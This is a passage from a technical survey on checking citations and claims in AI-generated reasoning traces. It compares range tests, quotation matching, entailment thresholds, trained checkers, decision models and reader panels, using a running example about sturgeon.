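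The mean was 0.238 on the 1,000 ScienceQA questions and 0.280 on 500 university-level questions from another set, MMMU. The formula divides by zero when an answer has no image citations, and the paper does not explain how such answers are scored. The means therefore don't establish that about three quarters of the image citations pointed to images that did not exist.

Only 52.3% of the ScienceQA questions have an image. Suppose the answers to the rest contain no image citations. If each of those answers scores 0, a mean of 0.238 corresponds to about 0.46 on the questions with images. If each scores a neutral 0.5, they account for the whole mean, and the questions with images must average almost 0.

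Every MMMU question has an image, but the Solver may still cite none. The paper also reports an "image-citation coverage" of 0.282 on MMMU, almost the same as the precision there. That would fit a Solver that seldom cited images but nearly always used a valid index when it did, if answers with no image citations scored 0. This is a guess, because the paper gives no formula for coverage. Counting the out-of-range image citations and the answers that cite no image would show whether it is right.

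### Quotations and source locators

Shifted numbering can't be detected from an index alone, so the system can require the Solver to put a few words copied from the chunk beside each index. A program can then search for those words in the cited chunk. In the example above, the words copied from Text 2 would be missing from the chunk that the Verifier opened, and the program could search the other chunks to find the right one.

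An exact quotation can still fail to support the claim. For example, the Solver could copy "many sturgeon move between sea and river" from Text 4 and cite it for claim 3, which the quotation contradicts.

Exact matching also rejects some genuine quotations over trivial differences. For example, a May 2026 version of Anthropic's documentation includes the sample quotation "The grass is green.", which has 19 characters, but gives positions that span 20. The extra character is the space after the full stop, so a strict comparison would fail. A program can safely ignore differences in spacing, but looser matching is dangerous because it could treat "can" and "cannot", which differ by only three letters, as the same word.

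Sauron examines records of what an AI agent did and the files and data the agent left behind, so some of the evidence is not a passage of text. Each claim comes with an evidence type and a source locator, which is the address of the evidence. For example, if the claim is that a user's savings goal is $20,000, the type is a stored value and the locator is the path to that value in the user's budget data.

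A claim's type determines what its locator must contain. A claim about the order of two events needs exactly two different events, and a claim that two sources disagree needs a reference to each. Sauron rejects a claim with an incomplete or unsuitable locator before checking the claim's content. If the locator is acceptable, Sauron tries to retrieve the source. If it cannot, it rejects the claim and returns the reason. In one example, an investigating model proposes that the agent emailed a report, but Sauron cannot find the cited source.

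Once Sauron has the source, it compares simple facts mechanically and sends the rest to a model that sees only the claim and the cited content. The model matters more for accuracy. When Sanayei and colleagues removed it, the F1 score fell by 0.03 from 0.96, the same drop as when they removed all checks on the content of claims.

Claims that something is absent need a wider search. To confirm that an agent never used a tool, Sauron goes through every recorded tool call. Similarly, a statement that "none of the texts mentions teeth" has to cite all ten sturgeon texts, since no single chunk could establish it.

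### VERITYGATE's four gates

Gupta's VERITYGATE adds further rules to the existence test. An optimisation program chooses credit cards for a customer, and a language model explains the choice. With each claim, the model declares the claim's type and lists the evidence identifiers, names and numbers that it uses. A program then applies four gates, and a claim must pass them all:

- Each evidence identifier exists in the optimisation program's output.
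- Each name is on a list of allowed names.
- Each number exactly matches an allowed string of characters.
- The cited evidence is of the kind that the claim's type requires. For example, a comparison of two cards must cite the record of which card wins in that spending category.

Before any attempt at repair, the gates rejected 80.3% of the claims from GPT-4o-mini and 47.9% of those from Claude Sonnet 4.6. These percentages do not measure how often the explanations were false or how often the models invented evidence. GPT-4o-mini made six errors of the first kind, a missing identifier, in 150 explanations containing roughly 1,200 claims. Sonnet made one such error in roughly 2,000 claims.

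Nearly all of Sonnet's rejections came from the fourth gate, which rejects even a true statement if it cites the wrong kind of record. The third gate also rejects claims over harmless differences in format, such as 2400.0 where the list has 2400.00. Three people reviewed 25 claims, none of which had failed only the fourth gate. All three accepted four claims that the program had rejected mainly because of number formats.

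VERITYGATE also made the opposite error, passing a claim that all three reviewers rejected. The model had declared no sources, names or numbers for that claim, so the gates had nothing to test. VERITYGATE checks only what the model declares, not the sentence itself. If the sturgeon solver listed Text 2 in a separate field but wrote "Text 12" in the sentence, such a program would pass it. A checker for reasoning traces should read the citation in the sentence, or at least confirm that it matches the declared one.

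The fourth gate suggests that, in traces with images, an observation about the photograph should cite an image and a general fact about sturgeon should cite a text. "The image shows a mouth at the tip of the snout (Text 3)" passes the range test but breaks this rule because it cites a text for an observation about the photograph.

### Interfaces that return only valid pointers

A system can also prevent out-of-range citations instead of catching them afterwards. The programmer Simon Willison describes Deterministic Quoting, a design by Matt Yeung in which software copies quotations straight from the source documents, so the model cannot alter their wording.

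Anthropic's citation feature works in a similar way. The software splits each document into sentences, or keeps the blocks if a developer has already divided it. The model writes its citations in a fixed internal format, and the software converts them into positions in the documents and extracts the quoted text. In May 2026 Anthropic described these citations as "guaranteed to contain valid pointers to the provided documents". In a separate guide, Anthropic promises that the feature will not cite documents or locations that the developer did not supply.

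With such an interface, claim 5 could not cite a twelfth text. The solver could still attach Text 7 to claim 4, however, because the interface ensures only that a cited text exists, not that it supports the claim.

The feature does not cover every claim either. In its November 2026 documentation, Anthropic tells developers who extract data from a document to check that each value has at least one citation, since the software does not ensure it. If the prompt requests only structured data, the response may contain few citations or none. The feature also cannot cite images, or scanned pages without extractable text, so the photograph behind claim 1 would still need an ordinary image index and a range test.

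### Web links

The range test gives a definite answer because the system has a complete list of the evidence it supplied. No such list exists for web pages or published works. If a link fails, the page may never have existed, but it may also have moved, or the site may have blocked the program.

Onweller and colleagues asked 14 models to write research reports with links in response to 130 questions. A program tested whether each link opened. A language model then judged whether the linked page was on the same subject as the statement citing it, and whether the page supported the facts in that statement. For the eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, more than 94% of links worked and more than 80% of pages were relevant, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the statements.

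| Model | Links that worked | Relevant pages | Statements supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

The support figures may be somewhat low. The parser assumes that a link at the end of a passage covers all the uncited sentences before it, so a sentence can fail because it was checked against a source that the model cited only for a later sentence. The judge also counted uncertain cases as failures. Even so, a working link is poor evidence that the statement beside it is well sourced.

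In a second experiment with a similar result, Onweller and colleagues varied the limit on two models' searches and other tool calls. As the limit rose from 2 to 150, support for GPT-5.4's statements fell from 78.6% to 16.7%, and support for Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 80.0% to 57.9%. The share of working links stayed above 92% throughout, so an operator who monitored only the links would have missed the decline.

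### References to published work

A program can check a scholarly reference by searching databases for its title. In *GHOSTCITE*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) did this for 2.2 million references in 56,381 papers from eight computer science conferences. Their program flagged a reference when it found no title that was at least 90% similar, letter by letter. After the researchers removed errors made in reading the PDF files, 2,530 flagged references remained, and sixteen assistants spent about a month looking for them by hand.

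They found that 51.4% of the flagged references were valid, 19.4% were non-academic sources such as websites and software, and only 29.2% were invalid. Most of the invalid ones could not be traced, while the rest had errors such as a wrong title.

Most of the program's flags were mistaken because invalid references were so rare. It wrongly flagged fewer than one reference in a thousand, but in a collection of 2.2 million that came to 1,791 false flags, compared with 739 invalid references that it found. Verifiers of reasoning traces have the same problem whenever the errors they look for are uncommon.

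The number of invalid references that the program missed is uncertain. The researchers checked 400 references that it had passed and found no invalid ones. That result is still compatible with an error rate of about 0.7%, or some 16,000 missed references.

Xu, Qiu and colleagues asked 13 language models released in 2024 and 2025 to classify 100 references as valid or invalid. Half of the references were valid. Even with web search, the models classified only 38% correctly on average, which is worse than random guessing.

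Misreading a real reference can also make it look invented. In the first version of İlter (2026), *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, 17.0% of the references in 50 surveys of AI research appeared to cite works that don't exist. İlter later found that the program had damaged many of these references while extracting text from PDF files, for instance by adding stray characters to the end of a valid identifier. The second version read the references from the papers' source files and never treated a failed lookup as proof that a work did not exist. It found 13 fabricated references among 9,012, or 0.14%.

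Two of the 13 carried the correct identifier of a real paper, so they pass a test that only checks whether the paper exists. One of them gave *Self-Refine* invented authors and added "with GPT-4" to its title. As with a shifted chunk number, the program has to compare the reference's description with what the identifier points to.

*CITECHECK* (Khajavi, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) automates that comparison. The system searches scholarly databases for the closest real work, and a language model scores how well the reference matches it. If an identifier leads to a paper with a very different title, a second model call reviews the case. On a test set of physics references, the system correctly classified 88.9% as accurate, real but with wrong details, or fabricated. But a third of the references in the full data set were fabricated, far more than İlter found in published surveys. At İlter's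 rate, most references such a system flagged as fabricated would probably be real.

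## Judging whether the cited text supports, omits or contradicts the claim

For each sturgeon claim that cites an existing text, the verifier next compares the claim with the cited chunk. Only claim 2 should pass this check.

### The three verdicts

The verifier gives one of three verdicts:

- Supported: the text establishes every part of the claim.
- Contradicted: the text contains a statement that cannot be true if the claim is true.
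- Unsupported: the text does neither.

By these definitions, Text 2 supports claim 2 (sturgeon feed on the river bed), and Text 4 contradicts claim 3 (sturgeon live only in fresh water). Claim 4 (sturgeon can reach four metres) is unsupported because Text 7 covers only diet. If Text 7 stated that no sturgeon exceeds three metres, it would contradict claim 4, even though the claim is true.

A verifier that rejects a claim should be able to point to the statement that contradicts it. *LLMpedia* (2026), which checks encyclopedia articles written by a language model, instructs its judge in the prompt to answer "refuted" only if the evidence contains an explicit statement incompatible with the claim. According to the paper, a judge without this rule treats a claim as refuted when the evidence doesn't mention it, and so labels too many claims false.

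### Borderline cases

The definitions leave some cases that need a decision in advance. The examples below are invented.

| Case | Claim | Cited text | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial support | Sturgeon have barbels and no teeth | Sturgeon have barbels | Unsupported |
| Paraphrase | Sturgeon eat off the bottom of the river | Sturgeon feed on the river bed | Supported |
| Rounding and units | This fish was about four metres long | This fish was 13 feet long | Supported |
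| Negation | Sturgeon often feed at the surface | Sturgeon seldom feed at the surface | Contradicted |
| Date | Sturgeon lived in this river in 2020 | A survey in 1990 found sturgeon in this river | Unsupported |
| Claim wider than its source | All sturgeon migrate to the sea | Many sturgeon move between sea and river | Unsupported |

Partial support counts as a failure under the strict definition. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) uses this definition, treating a claim as supported only if the evidence covers everything in it, and as "inconclusive" if some part cannot be verified. *CoVer* (2026) tests a separate label, "partially supported", for claims with some supported parts and some unsupported or refuted ones. Splitting the claim is better, because that label doesn't show whether the source omits or contradicts the parts it fails to support.

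Verifiers can also be too strict. *Peerify* (2026) checks claims from peer reviews against the papers under review. In 55.3% of the errors in one part of its test, the verifier found the right passage but did not mark the claim as supported because the passage did not repeat a fine detail, such as an exact count or a pointer to an appendix. A missing pointer seldom matters, but a missing count does if the claim depends on it.

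A paraphrase is harder to recognise when doing so requires outside knowledge. *When Citations Mislead?* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) tested models on claims about New York court decisions. One claim described an appeal from a conviction for "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident", but the decision gave only the number of the law that the defendant had broken. Models frequently marked the claim as supported, while the benchmark counts it as "not found" because the description appears nowhere in the decision. A New York lawyer might reasonably consider the claim supported, but the strict label stops a model from filling gaps in the source from memory. Models also make the opposite mistake. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) found that models often failed to recognise informal paraphrases of scientific findings and answered "not enough information".

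Judging a numerical claim requires comparing its amount and qualifiers with those in the cited text. If the text gives thirteen feet, which is 3.96 metres, it supports "about four metres" and contradicts "more than four metres". In *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs*, Lakshmi Narayanan, Narenkarthik and Naren Kumar (2026) tell their models to pay attention to units and to words such as "approximately" and "greater than".

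Small verifiers have trouble with negation and dates. A one-billion-parameter model trained for *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?* (2026) mishandled both and tended to accept claims that shared many words with the text, as "often feed at the surface" does with "seldom feed at the surface". Larger models usually notice a direct reversal. When Demir and Canbaz reversed the outcome of a case, such as by changing "affirmed" to "reversed", seven models gave the right verdict 96% of the time on average. They scored only 86% when a claim attributed the majority's ruling to a dissenting judge or a dissenting judge's view to the majority, because they had to keep track of who was speaking.

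A claim and its source can also disagree because each is correct for a different time. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) audited 606 claims that a verifier had marked as refuted, and 37 of them followed a different version of the guidelines from the one in the verifier's collection. The verifier can only compare a claim with the version it has, so it should report that version's date with the verdict.

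The claim about all sturgeon is broader than its source, which uses "many". Strictly, "many" leaves open whether the rest migrate too, so the claim is unsupported. In ordinary speech, "many" often implies "not all", so some annotators would label the claim contradicted. When a text supports a weaker claim and rules out the stronger one, the stronger claim is contradicted. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) gives the example of a claim that someone promised to ban a technology, when the evidence refutes a blanket ban but supports a weaker restriction. The paper's prompt labels this case "conflicting", which is less informative than "contradicted".

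That label fits better when two sources conflict. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* uses a fourth verdict, "conflicting evidence", for this case. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, a claim is contradicted if any search result contradicts part of it, and inconclusive if one result supports that part while another contradicts it, so the same claim can meet both definitions. For a trace with citations, the verifier can give its verdict on the cited chunk and add that another chunk conflicts with it.

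### Merging "unsupported" with "contradicted"

Many benchmarks have only two labels. LLM-AggreFact, a collection of human-labelled data sets widely used to rank checkers, marks each claim as supported or not. *MiniCheck*, the paper that introduced it, left out the contradiction label because contradictions were rare in the data.

With two labels, claims 3 and 4 receive the same verdict although they need different repairs. Claim 4 needs a better source, while claim 3 needs new wording. Searching for a source that supports claim 3 would waste time or, worse, might turn up a bad one.

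Error rates also become hard to compare. *MedRAGChecker* (Ji, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) defines the hallucination rate of a medical answer as the share of its claims that are contradicted. Rao and colleagues report a hallucination rate of 59.2% for CaVe-VLM-CoT on science questions, which is 100% minus the 40.8% of factual sentences that the evidence supported. For claims 2, 3 and 4 of the sturgeon trace, the rate would be one third by the first definition and two thirds by the second.

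A checker that looks only for contradictions misses most invented details. *Catching Hallucinated Citations in Video-LLM Question Answering* (2026) compared claims about video frames with machine-written captions of those frames. Of the 11 fabricated claims it caught, 4 were contradicted by the caption and 7 were neither supported nor contradicted. Captions describe what is in a frame, so when a claim invents a car, the caption does not mention that there is no car.

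Demir and Canbaz measured how often models confuse the three verdicts. A language model wrote supported claims about 85 court decisions, then altered them to make refuted and not-found claims, for 3,396 claims in all. Seven models read each full decision and judged the claims. Each column below shows their verdicts on one kind of claim.

| Models' verdict | Claims that were supported | Claims that were refuted | Claims that were not found |
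|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 97.8% | 4.3% | 15.4% |
| Refuted | 2.0% | 94.3% | 5.4% |
| Not found | 0.2% | 1.4% | 79.2% |

The models seldom confused missing support with contradiction. Their main error was accepting "not-found" claims, which the decision did not address. Much of this error came from one weak model, Llama 3.3 70B, which accepted 48.8% of these claims. The other six accepted 9.9% on average, still about twice the rate at which they accepted refuted claims. A two-label benchmark with few not-found claims would make all seven models look safer than they are.

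The cardiology audit found much more confusion. Of the 606 claims that the verifier had marked as refuted, 284 (47%) contradicted the guidelines. Another 235 were consistent with the guidelines, and 50 were correct according to an outside source and not directly contradicted by the guidelines. Many of the 606 claims were repeats, and after the auditors grouped them, 59 of the 160 distinct claims were real contradictions. The audit covered only claims that the verifier had rejected, so it gives no overall error rate, but it shows that a "refuted" label can be wrong more often than right.

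### Entailment models with a threshold

An entailment model takes the evidence as its premise and the claim as its hypothesis. It returns probabilities for entailment, contradiction and neutrality, which add up to 1 and correspond to the claim being supported, contradicted or unsupported. A checker can choose the label with the highest probability, or it can accept a claim whenever the probability of entailment exceeds a threshold.

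The threshold sets the balance between missed errors and false alarms. At a threshold of 0.50, the verifier in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) detected 85.8% of the unsupported claims, but 1,549 of its 2,584 flags were on claims that annotators had not marked.

Most entailment models learned from pairs of sentences, so a checker usually divides a long text and combines the results. Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues did this for claims from medical and other scientific research. They picked the five most relevant sentences for each claim, had the model judge each one separately, and weighted the results by relevance. If Rᵢ is the relevance of sentence i, eᵢ its probability of entailment and cᵢ its probability of contradiction, then:

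P(support) = ΣRᵢeᵢ ÷ (ΣRᵢeᵢ + ΣRᵢcᵢ)

P(contradiction) = 1 − P(support)

The verdict is "support" or "contradict" if the corresponding figure is at least 0.52, and "not enough evidence" otherwise. The formula leaves out the neutral probabilities so that four irrelevant sentences cannot outweigh one that clearly supports or contradicts the claim.

This is a serious problem for claims like claim 4. Suppose the model compares the claim with five sentences on diet and rates each one 95% neutral, 3% entailment and 2% contradiction. P(support) is then 0.03 ÷ (0.03 + 0.02) = 0.6, so the verdict is "support", even though the model rated every sentence as almost certainly irrelevant. The checker returns "not enough evidence" only when P(support) is between 0.48 and 0.52.

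Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues chose this rule on a development set that had no claims with insufficient evidence, but half of their test claims had insufficient evidence. This difference probably explains much of why the checker's macro F1 was only 0.32, against 0.79 for the best language model. Another rule they tried takes the highest entailment probability and the highest contradiction probability among the five sentences, and requires the larger of the two to pass the threshold. It would have handled claim 4 correctly, because 0.03 is far below the threshold.

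Some systems measure similarity instead of entailment, which is a weaker test. *KIRA* (Goswami and Deep, 2026) checks statements against retrieved images and their captions by averaging a similarity score with a measure of word overlap. Every version of the system received a perfect grounding score, even those whose answers matched the reference answers much less closely. The score therefore did not distinguish better answers from worse ones, although the test was tiny, with two to five questions in each of four fields.

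### Small models trained for the task

An entailment model that reads one sentence at a time cannot combine facts from two, so researchers have trained small models to compare a claim with a whole passage. One such model, AlignScore (2023), gives a text and a claim a single score for how well they agree. MiniCheck followed in 2024 with training data designed to require several facts at once.

The training data for MiniCheck comes from two procedures. One begins with a claim that a person wrote:

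1. GPT-3.5 splits the claim into atomic facts.
2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that establish it only in combination.
3. GPT-4 writes a document that includes all the sentences, which gives a supported example.
4. GPT-4 writes the document again without one of the sentences. If a check confirms that the fact no longer follows, this gives an unsupported example.

A document might support the claim that a beluga sturgeon reached four metres with two sentences, "The fish in the museum is four metres long" and "The fish in the museum is a beluga sturgeon". Without the second sentence, the document still mentions a four-metre fish but no longer supports the claim. A checker that relies on shared words will probably miss the difference.

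The procedure also combines the atomic facts into shorter claims. Even with a sentence missing, the document still supports the shorter claims that do not depend on that sentence. The same document therefore appears with different verdicts, so the model has to check the individual facts.

The other procedure starts with a human-written document, because documents written by GPT-4 may not resemble real ones. GPT-4 summarises each third of the document in one sentence. A program then deletes the document's sentences one at a time, and GPT-4 judges whether each fact in the summary still follows from the remaining text. The procedure also pairs each summary with the other two thirds of the document, which may support it indirectly.

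The two procedures produced about 14,000 examples. MiniCheck added 21,000 from ANLI, a set of entailment problems that earlier models had got wrong, and gave ANLI's contradictions and neutral cases the same label, "unsupported". Nearly all the unsupported examples in MiniCheck's own data come from omission, so the model learned about contradiction mainly from ANLI.

The best version of MiniCheck has 770 million parameters. It scores each claim against a document and accepts the claim if the score exceeds 0.5. With several documents, it takes the highest score, so one supporting document is enough even if another contradicts the claim.

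### Prompted general models and decision models

A general language model can act as a verifier without special training. The prompt contains the claim, the evidence, definitions of the verdicts, an output format and an instruction to ignore outside knowledge. In the study by Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues, three such models received the same five sentences as the entailment model, but all at once, so they could combine evidence from several sentences. They could also return "not enough evidence" directly.

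The choice between a small checker and a general model can change the result considerably. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) used both to check 2,000 claims from Reddit's AI search tool. The small checker, MiniCheck, flagged 28.8% of the claims as unsupported, a general language model flagged 11.0%, and both flagged 8.7%.

A general model normally produces text, even when the system needs only a verdict. In 2026 several companies released decision models, which instead return a choice from a fixed list with a probability for each option. Examples are TypeSafe's Jev, Cloudflare's Clef, Perplexity's Decider, Liquid AI's d1-ultra and Bespoke Labs' Nimble.

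In *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026), Do Rosario and Atef of the chatbot company CustomGPT.ai describe how such a check works. The request to Jev contains the claim, the evidence, and a question whose permitted answers are "supported" and "not supported". Jev returns one of the two and a probability, with no explanation. In their test, Jev cost about 5 cents per thousand claims, compared with $8.93 for GPT-6 Astra. They offered only two answers because their test data had only two labels, but the list could contain three.

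Probabilities can come from different sources, and Do Rosario and Atef distinguish between them. Jev includes a probability in its output. For some general models, a developer can calculate one from the probabilities of the words in the answer. GPT-6 Astra does not provide those word probabilities, and Do Rosario and Atef decline to substitute the confidence it states in words, because that measures something else.

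A verdict with a probability of 0.9 can be taken as right nine times in ten only if someone has checked this on similar claims. The probability may also be a poor guide to which verdicts are wrong. Do Rosario and Atef sent GPT-6 Astra the claims on which Jev was least confident, but this worked no better than sending a similar number chosen at random.

### Panels of readers

A panel gives the same claim to several models and combines their answers. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) describes a panel of three readers: two commercial decision models, A and B, and a general model, C. Hobbs and Hinson are founders and shareholders of Genstrata, which sells GauntletScore. They have published its verdicts on a benchmark but keep its code, prompts, thresholds and reader names secret.

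GauntletScore works in five stages. A fast model first classifies the claim and identifies what needs checking. The system then turns each part of the claim into a question with a fixed set of answers and sends it to the readers. It stores every answer with its strength, the source and the reader's name, so a person can later see why a claim failed.

A scoring rule then combines the answers. It starts from even odds that the claim is supported and multiplies them by a likelihood ratio for each answer, which measures how strongly that answer favours support. If two answers each had a ratio of 4, the odds would rise to 4 to 1 and then 16 to 1, taking the probability of support from 50% to 80% and then 94%. The rule limits how far one answer can move the odds. It also counts evidence with a common origin only once, so if both answers relied on such evidence, the probability would stay at 80%.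 A claim with several parts holds only if every part holds.

In the last stage, the system resolves disagreements between readers. Readers A and B judge every claim. Unless both find a claim supported with high confidence, the system also asks reader C, which is slower and more expensive. A contradiction counts only if two readers agree on it. If the readers remain divided, the system takes a weighted vote.

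Suppose reader A overlooks the word "only" in claim 3 and accepts it, while reader B finds the contradiction. The system then asks reader C. The contradiction counts if C also finds it, but not if C accepts the claim, even though B was right. This rule prevents a single overcautious reader from rejecting a supported claim, but it misses errors that only one reader notices. In a sample of 2,992 claims, the panel kept more supported claims than reader C alone but caught fewer unsupported ones.

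GauntletScore also has a rule that compares the numbers in a claim with those in its source. On the benchmark, the rule rejected 107 supported claims and only 29 unsupported ones. Hobbs and Hinson do not explain the wrong rejections, but differences in rounding or units, as with the 13-foot fish, are an obvious risk.

Requiring agreement for every definite verdict can do more harm. Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues paired their entailment model with each language model, accepting "support" or "contradict" only when the two agreed and recording "not enough evidence" otherwise. This lowered the best language model's macro F1 from 0.79 to 0.74, because the weaker entailment model overturned many correct verdicts. A panel needs models of similar quality, or a rule that gives the weaker ones less influence.

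### The Verifier in CaVe-VLM-CoT

CaVe-VLM-CoT checks claims with one prompted model, the Verifier. Rao and colleagues ask it to act as a strict fact-checker, but not to report as errors any inferences from common knowledge, restatements of the question, or claims that the evidence partly supports. For each error it reports, the Verifier copies the claim, chooses one of four labels and describes what the evidence contains. The paper does not define the labels, and they overlap.

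| Claim | Most natural label | Other labels that could fit |
|---|---|---|
| 3: only in fresh water (Text 4) | Misrepresented | Fabricated |
| 4: can reach four metres (Text 7) | Not in evidence | Misrepresented, fabricated |
| 5: barbels (Text 12, which does not exist) | Fake citation | Not in evidence, fabricated |

None of the labels means "contradicted". "Misrepresented" could describe a source that contradicts the claim or one that makes a narrower statement. Elsewhere the paper lists only three types of failure and leaves out "not in evidence", the label closest to plain lack of support. Readers therefore have to infer from the Verifier's description of the evidence whether a source supports, omits or contradicts the claim.

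The partial-support exemption lets through more than compound sentences like the one about the beluga. "All sturgeon migrate to the sea" is partly supported, because Text 4 supports it for many sturgeon. Even claim 3 could pass, because Text 4 confirms that sturgeon spend time in rivers and contradicts nothing in the claim but the word "only". The common-knowledge exemption might excuse claim 4, since it is well known that some sturgeon are very large. It would have been safer to exempt fair paraphrases of the evidence and add an instruction to split any partly supported claim.

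The Verifier also rates the errors as none, minor or major, accepts or rejects the trace, and gives its confidence as high, medium or low. Major errors always lead to another search, but minor ones do so only if the Verifier's confidence is medium or low. The published prompt format does not explain how to tell minor errors from major ones. *Paper Reconstruction Evaluation* (2026), which checks papers written by AI, is clearer. It rates only contradicted claims, and counts wrong numbers, invented results and wrong descriptions of methods as major, and imprecise wording and overly strong generalisations as minor.

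### The cited chunk or all the chunks

A verifier can compare a claim with the chunk it cites or with everything the retriever found. In the sturgeon example, Text 8 gives record lengths. If it mentions a sturgeon longer than four metres, the evidence as a whole supports claim 4 even though the cited chunk, Text 7, does not, and the solver only needs to change the citation.

*SAGE* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that answers questions about pages from ancient Chinese books. The system compares each claim with the text of the page and everything else it has collected, then gives a verdict of supported, contradicted, insufficient or not applicable. This works well when readers want to know whether the answer has any basis. It works less well for a cited trace, because a reader who opens Text 7 will still find nothing about length, even if other evidence supports the claim.

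Using all the chunks also gives the checker more opportunities to be wrong. Suppose it has a 3% chance of accepting an unsupported claim based on any one irrelevant chunk. If the errors are independent, the chance that it accepts the claim based on at least one of ten such chunks is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26%. But a checker that reads only the cited chunk will miss any contradiction of the claim in the others. It can avoid both problems by judging the cited chunk first and reporting what it finds in the others separately.

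Neither method can find evidence that the retriever missed. In the part of *Peerify* that measured strictness, 36% of the errors occurred because the supporting passage was not among the retrieved chunks. The verifier's judgments were correct for the chunks it was given, so "unsupported" always means that the supplied evidence does not support the claim.

### Citation precision and AIS

Rao and colleagues use both approaches in their scores. Citation precision compares each claim with the chunk that it cites:

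Citation precision = (sum of the scores of all citations) ÷ (number of citations)

An entailment model scores a citation 1 if the cited chunk entails the claim, 0.5 if it is neutral and 0 if it contradicts the claim. ALCE's citation precision, by contrast, gives no credit to a neutral source.

AIS, named after the framework by Rashkin and colleagues, compares each factual sentence with every retrieved chunk:

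AIS = (factual sentences that at least one chunk entails with a probability above 0.35) ÷ (all factual sentences)

The citations for claims 2, 3 and 4 score 1, 0 and 0.5, so citation precision is 0.5. If Text 8 supports claim 4, AIS is two thirds, because claims 2 and 4 each have a supporting chunk. The two scores can differ by much more than they do here.

| Trace | Citation precision | AIS |
|---|---|---|
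| Claim 2 cites Text 2, followed by four factual sentences with no citation and no support | 1 | 0.2 |
| Claims 2 and 4 both cite Text 7, while Texts 2 and 8 support them | 0.5 | 1 |

Citation precision doesn't account for the four uncited sentences in the first trace, and AIS doesn't account for both citations being wrong in the second trace.

The threshold of 0.35 is also low. A sentence that a model rates 36% entailed and 60% neutral would count as supported under AIS. Rashkin and colleagues used the same name for a test in which people read each sentence in context, so the name suggests a stricter test than the one Rao and colleagues ran.

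The paper reports a citation precision of 0.543 on the science questions and a "text citation precision" of 0.322. It gives almost the same formula for both and does not explain the difference.

### Finer labels

Some checkers divide the errors further. Bai, Si and colleagues (2026), in *InFi-Check*, use six types, shown here with invented errors about sturgeon.

| Type | What is wrong | Example |
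|---|---|---|
| Predicate | The action or relation | Sturgeon avoid the river bed |
| Entity | The person or thing | Salmon have barbels (the text describes sturgeon) |
| Circumstance | The time, place or manner | Sturgeon live only in fresh water |
| Co-reference | What a pronoun or description refers to | "It" means the sturgeon in the text and the salmon in the claim |
| Discourse link | The order or cause of events | The fish moved before the flood (it moved afterwards) |
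| Extrinsic | Added information that the text lacks | Sturgeon can reach four metres |

Claim 3 fits the circumstance type and claim 4 fits the extrinsic type. Extrinsic errors are unsupported claims, while most of the other types are specific kinds of contradiction. An editor can use the label to find the word or phrase to check.

To produce training data, a language model writes a summary supported by a source document and finds the sentences that support each statement. It then inserts an error of a chosen type, for example by changing a forecast of growth to actual growth or shortening "net revenue attributable to the parent company" to "net revenue". Because the inserted error is known, every example comes with evidence, an error type, an explanation and a correction. Bai and colleagues trained two small models on 15,660 of these examples to produce all four.

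*HalluGuard* (2025) also generates contradicted and unverifiable claims separately, but its contradictions are meant to be noticeable "upon a quick read". A model trained on them may learn to catch only obvious contradictions. The subtler changes in *InFi-Check* are closer to the mistakes a good solver makes.

General models identified few discourse-link errors on Bai and colleagues' test. GPT-5 found 16.7%, compared with 88.9% for the better of the two trained models. But Bai and colleagues built that test with the same procedure as the training data. On FRANK, a collection of errors that people labelled with the same types, the trained model scored 77.2% and GPT-5 76.5%. The finer labels helped with the simpler task, since a model trained on the same examples with only two labels did worse on six ordinary benchmarks.

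*MedRAGChecker* keeps the three basic verdicts and adds a second source of evidence. An entailment model compares each medical claim with the retrieved passages, and a program looks up the claim in a knowledge graph, a database of relations such as which drugs treat or harm which conditions. One example claim is that aspirin is safe for children with viral infections. The passages do not mention Reye's syndrome, a dangerous reaction, and the entailment model gives the claim a probability of 0.93, compared with 0.05 from the knowledge graph.

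The system combines the two only when the first is above 0.7 and the second below 0.3. Otherwise it keeps the entailment model's figure. With p for the entailment probability, s for the graph's score and β for the weight on the text, the combined probability P satisfies:

logit(P) = β·logit(p) + (1 − β)·logit(s), where logit(x) = ln(x ÷ (1 − x))

For the aspirin claim, P is 0.18, which corresponds to a weight of about a quarter on the text. The system rejects the claim, which is useful to a patient. But the graph tests whether the claim is true, not whether the passages support it, so a verifier should report the two results separately.

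Adding a knowledge graph can again cause missing evidence to be mistaken for contradiction. One of the two graphs that Ji and colleagues tried covered 62.7% of the pairs of medical terms in the claims. Adding it raised the share of claims marked as contradicted from 29.2% to 34.2%. They attribute the rise to false contradictions on claims that the graph did not cover. With a graph that covered 94.2% of the pairs, and the rule for combining the scores, the share fell to 25.2%.

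## Checking statements about an image

Claim 3 and Text 4 are both sentences, so a verifier can compare their wording. Claim 1, that the image shows a mouth at the tip of the snout, cites a photograph, so the verifier has to work out what the photograph should contain if the claim is true, and then look for it.

### Turning a statement into a test

What the verifier looks for depends on the type of statement. The examples below are invented.

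| Type | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | The photograph shows a sturgeon | Look for a region that matches "sturgeon" |
| Attribute | The sturgeon is grey | Find the fish and ask what colour it is |
| Count | It has four barbels | Find each barbel separately and count them |
| Spatial relation | The sturgeon is to the left of the boat | Find both and compare their positions |
| Text | The sign reads "No fishing" | Transcribe the sign and compare the letters |
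| Chart value | The chart gives a length of 2 metres at age 20 | Read the line's height at age 20 against the length axis |

Most of these tests also depend on whether the objects are present in the image. A verifier should look for the boat first, because it can't determine which side of the boat the sturgeon is on without finding the boat.

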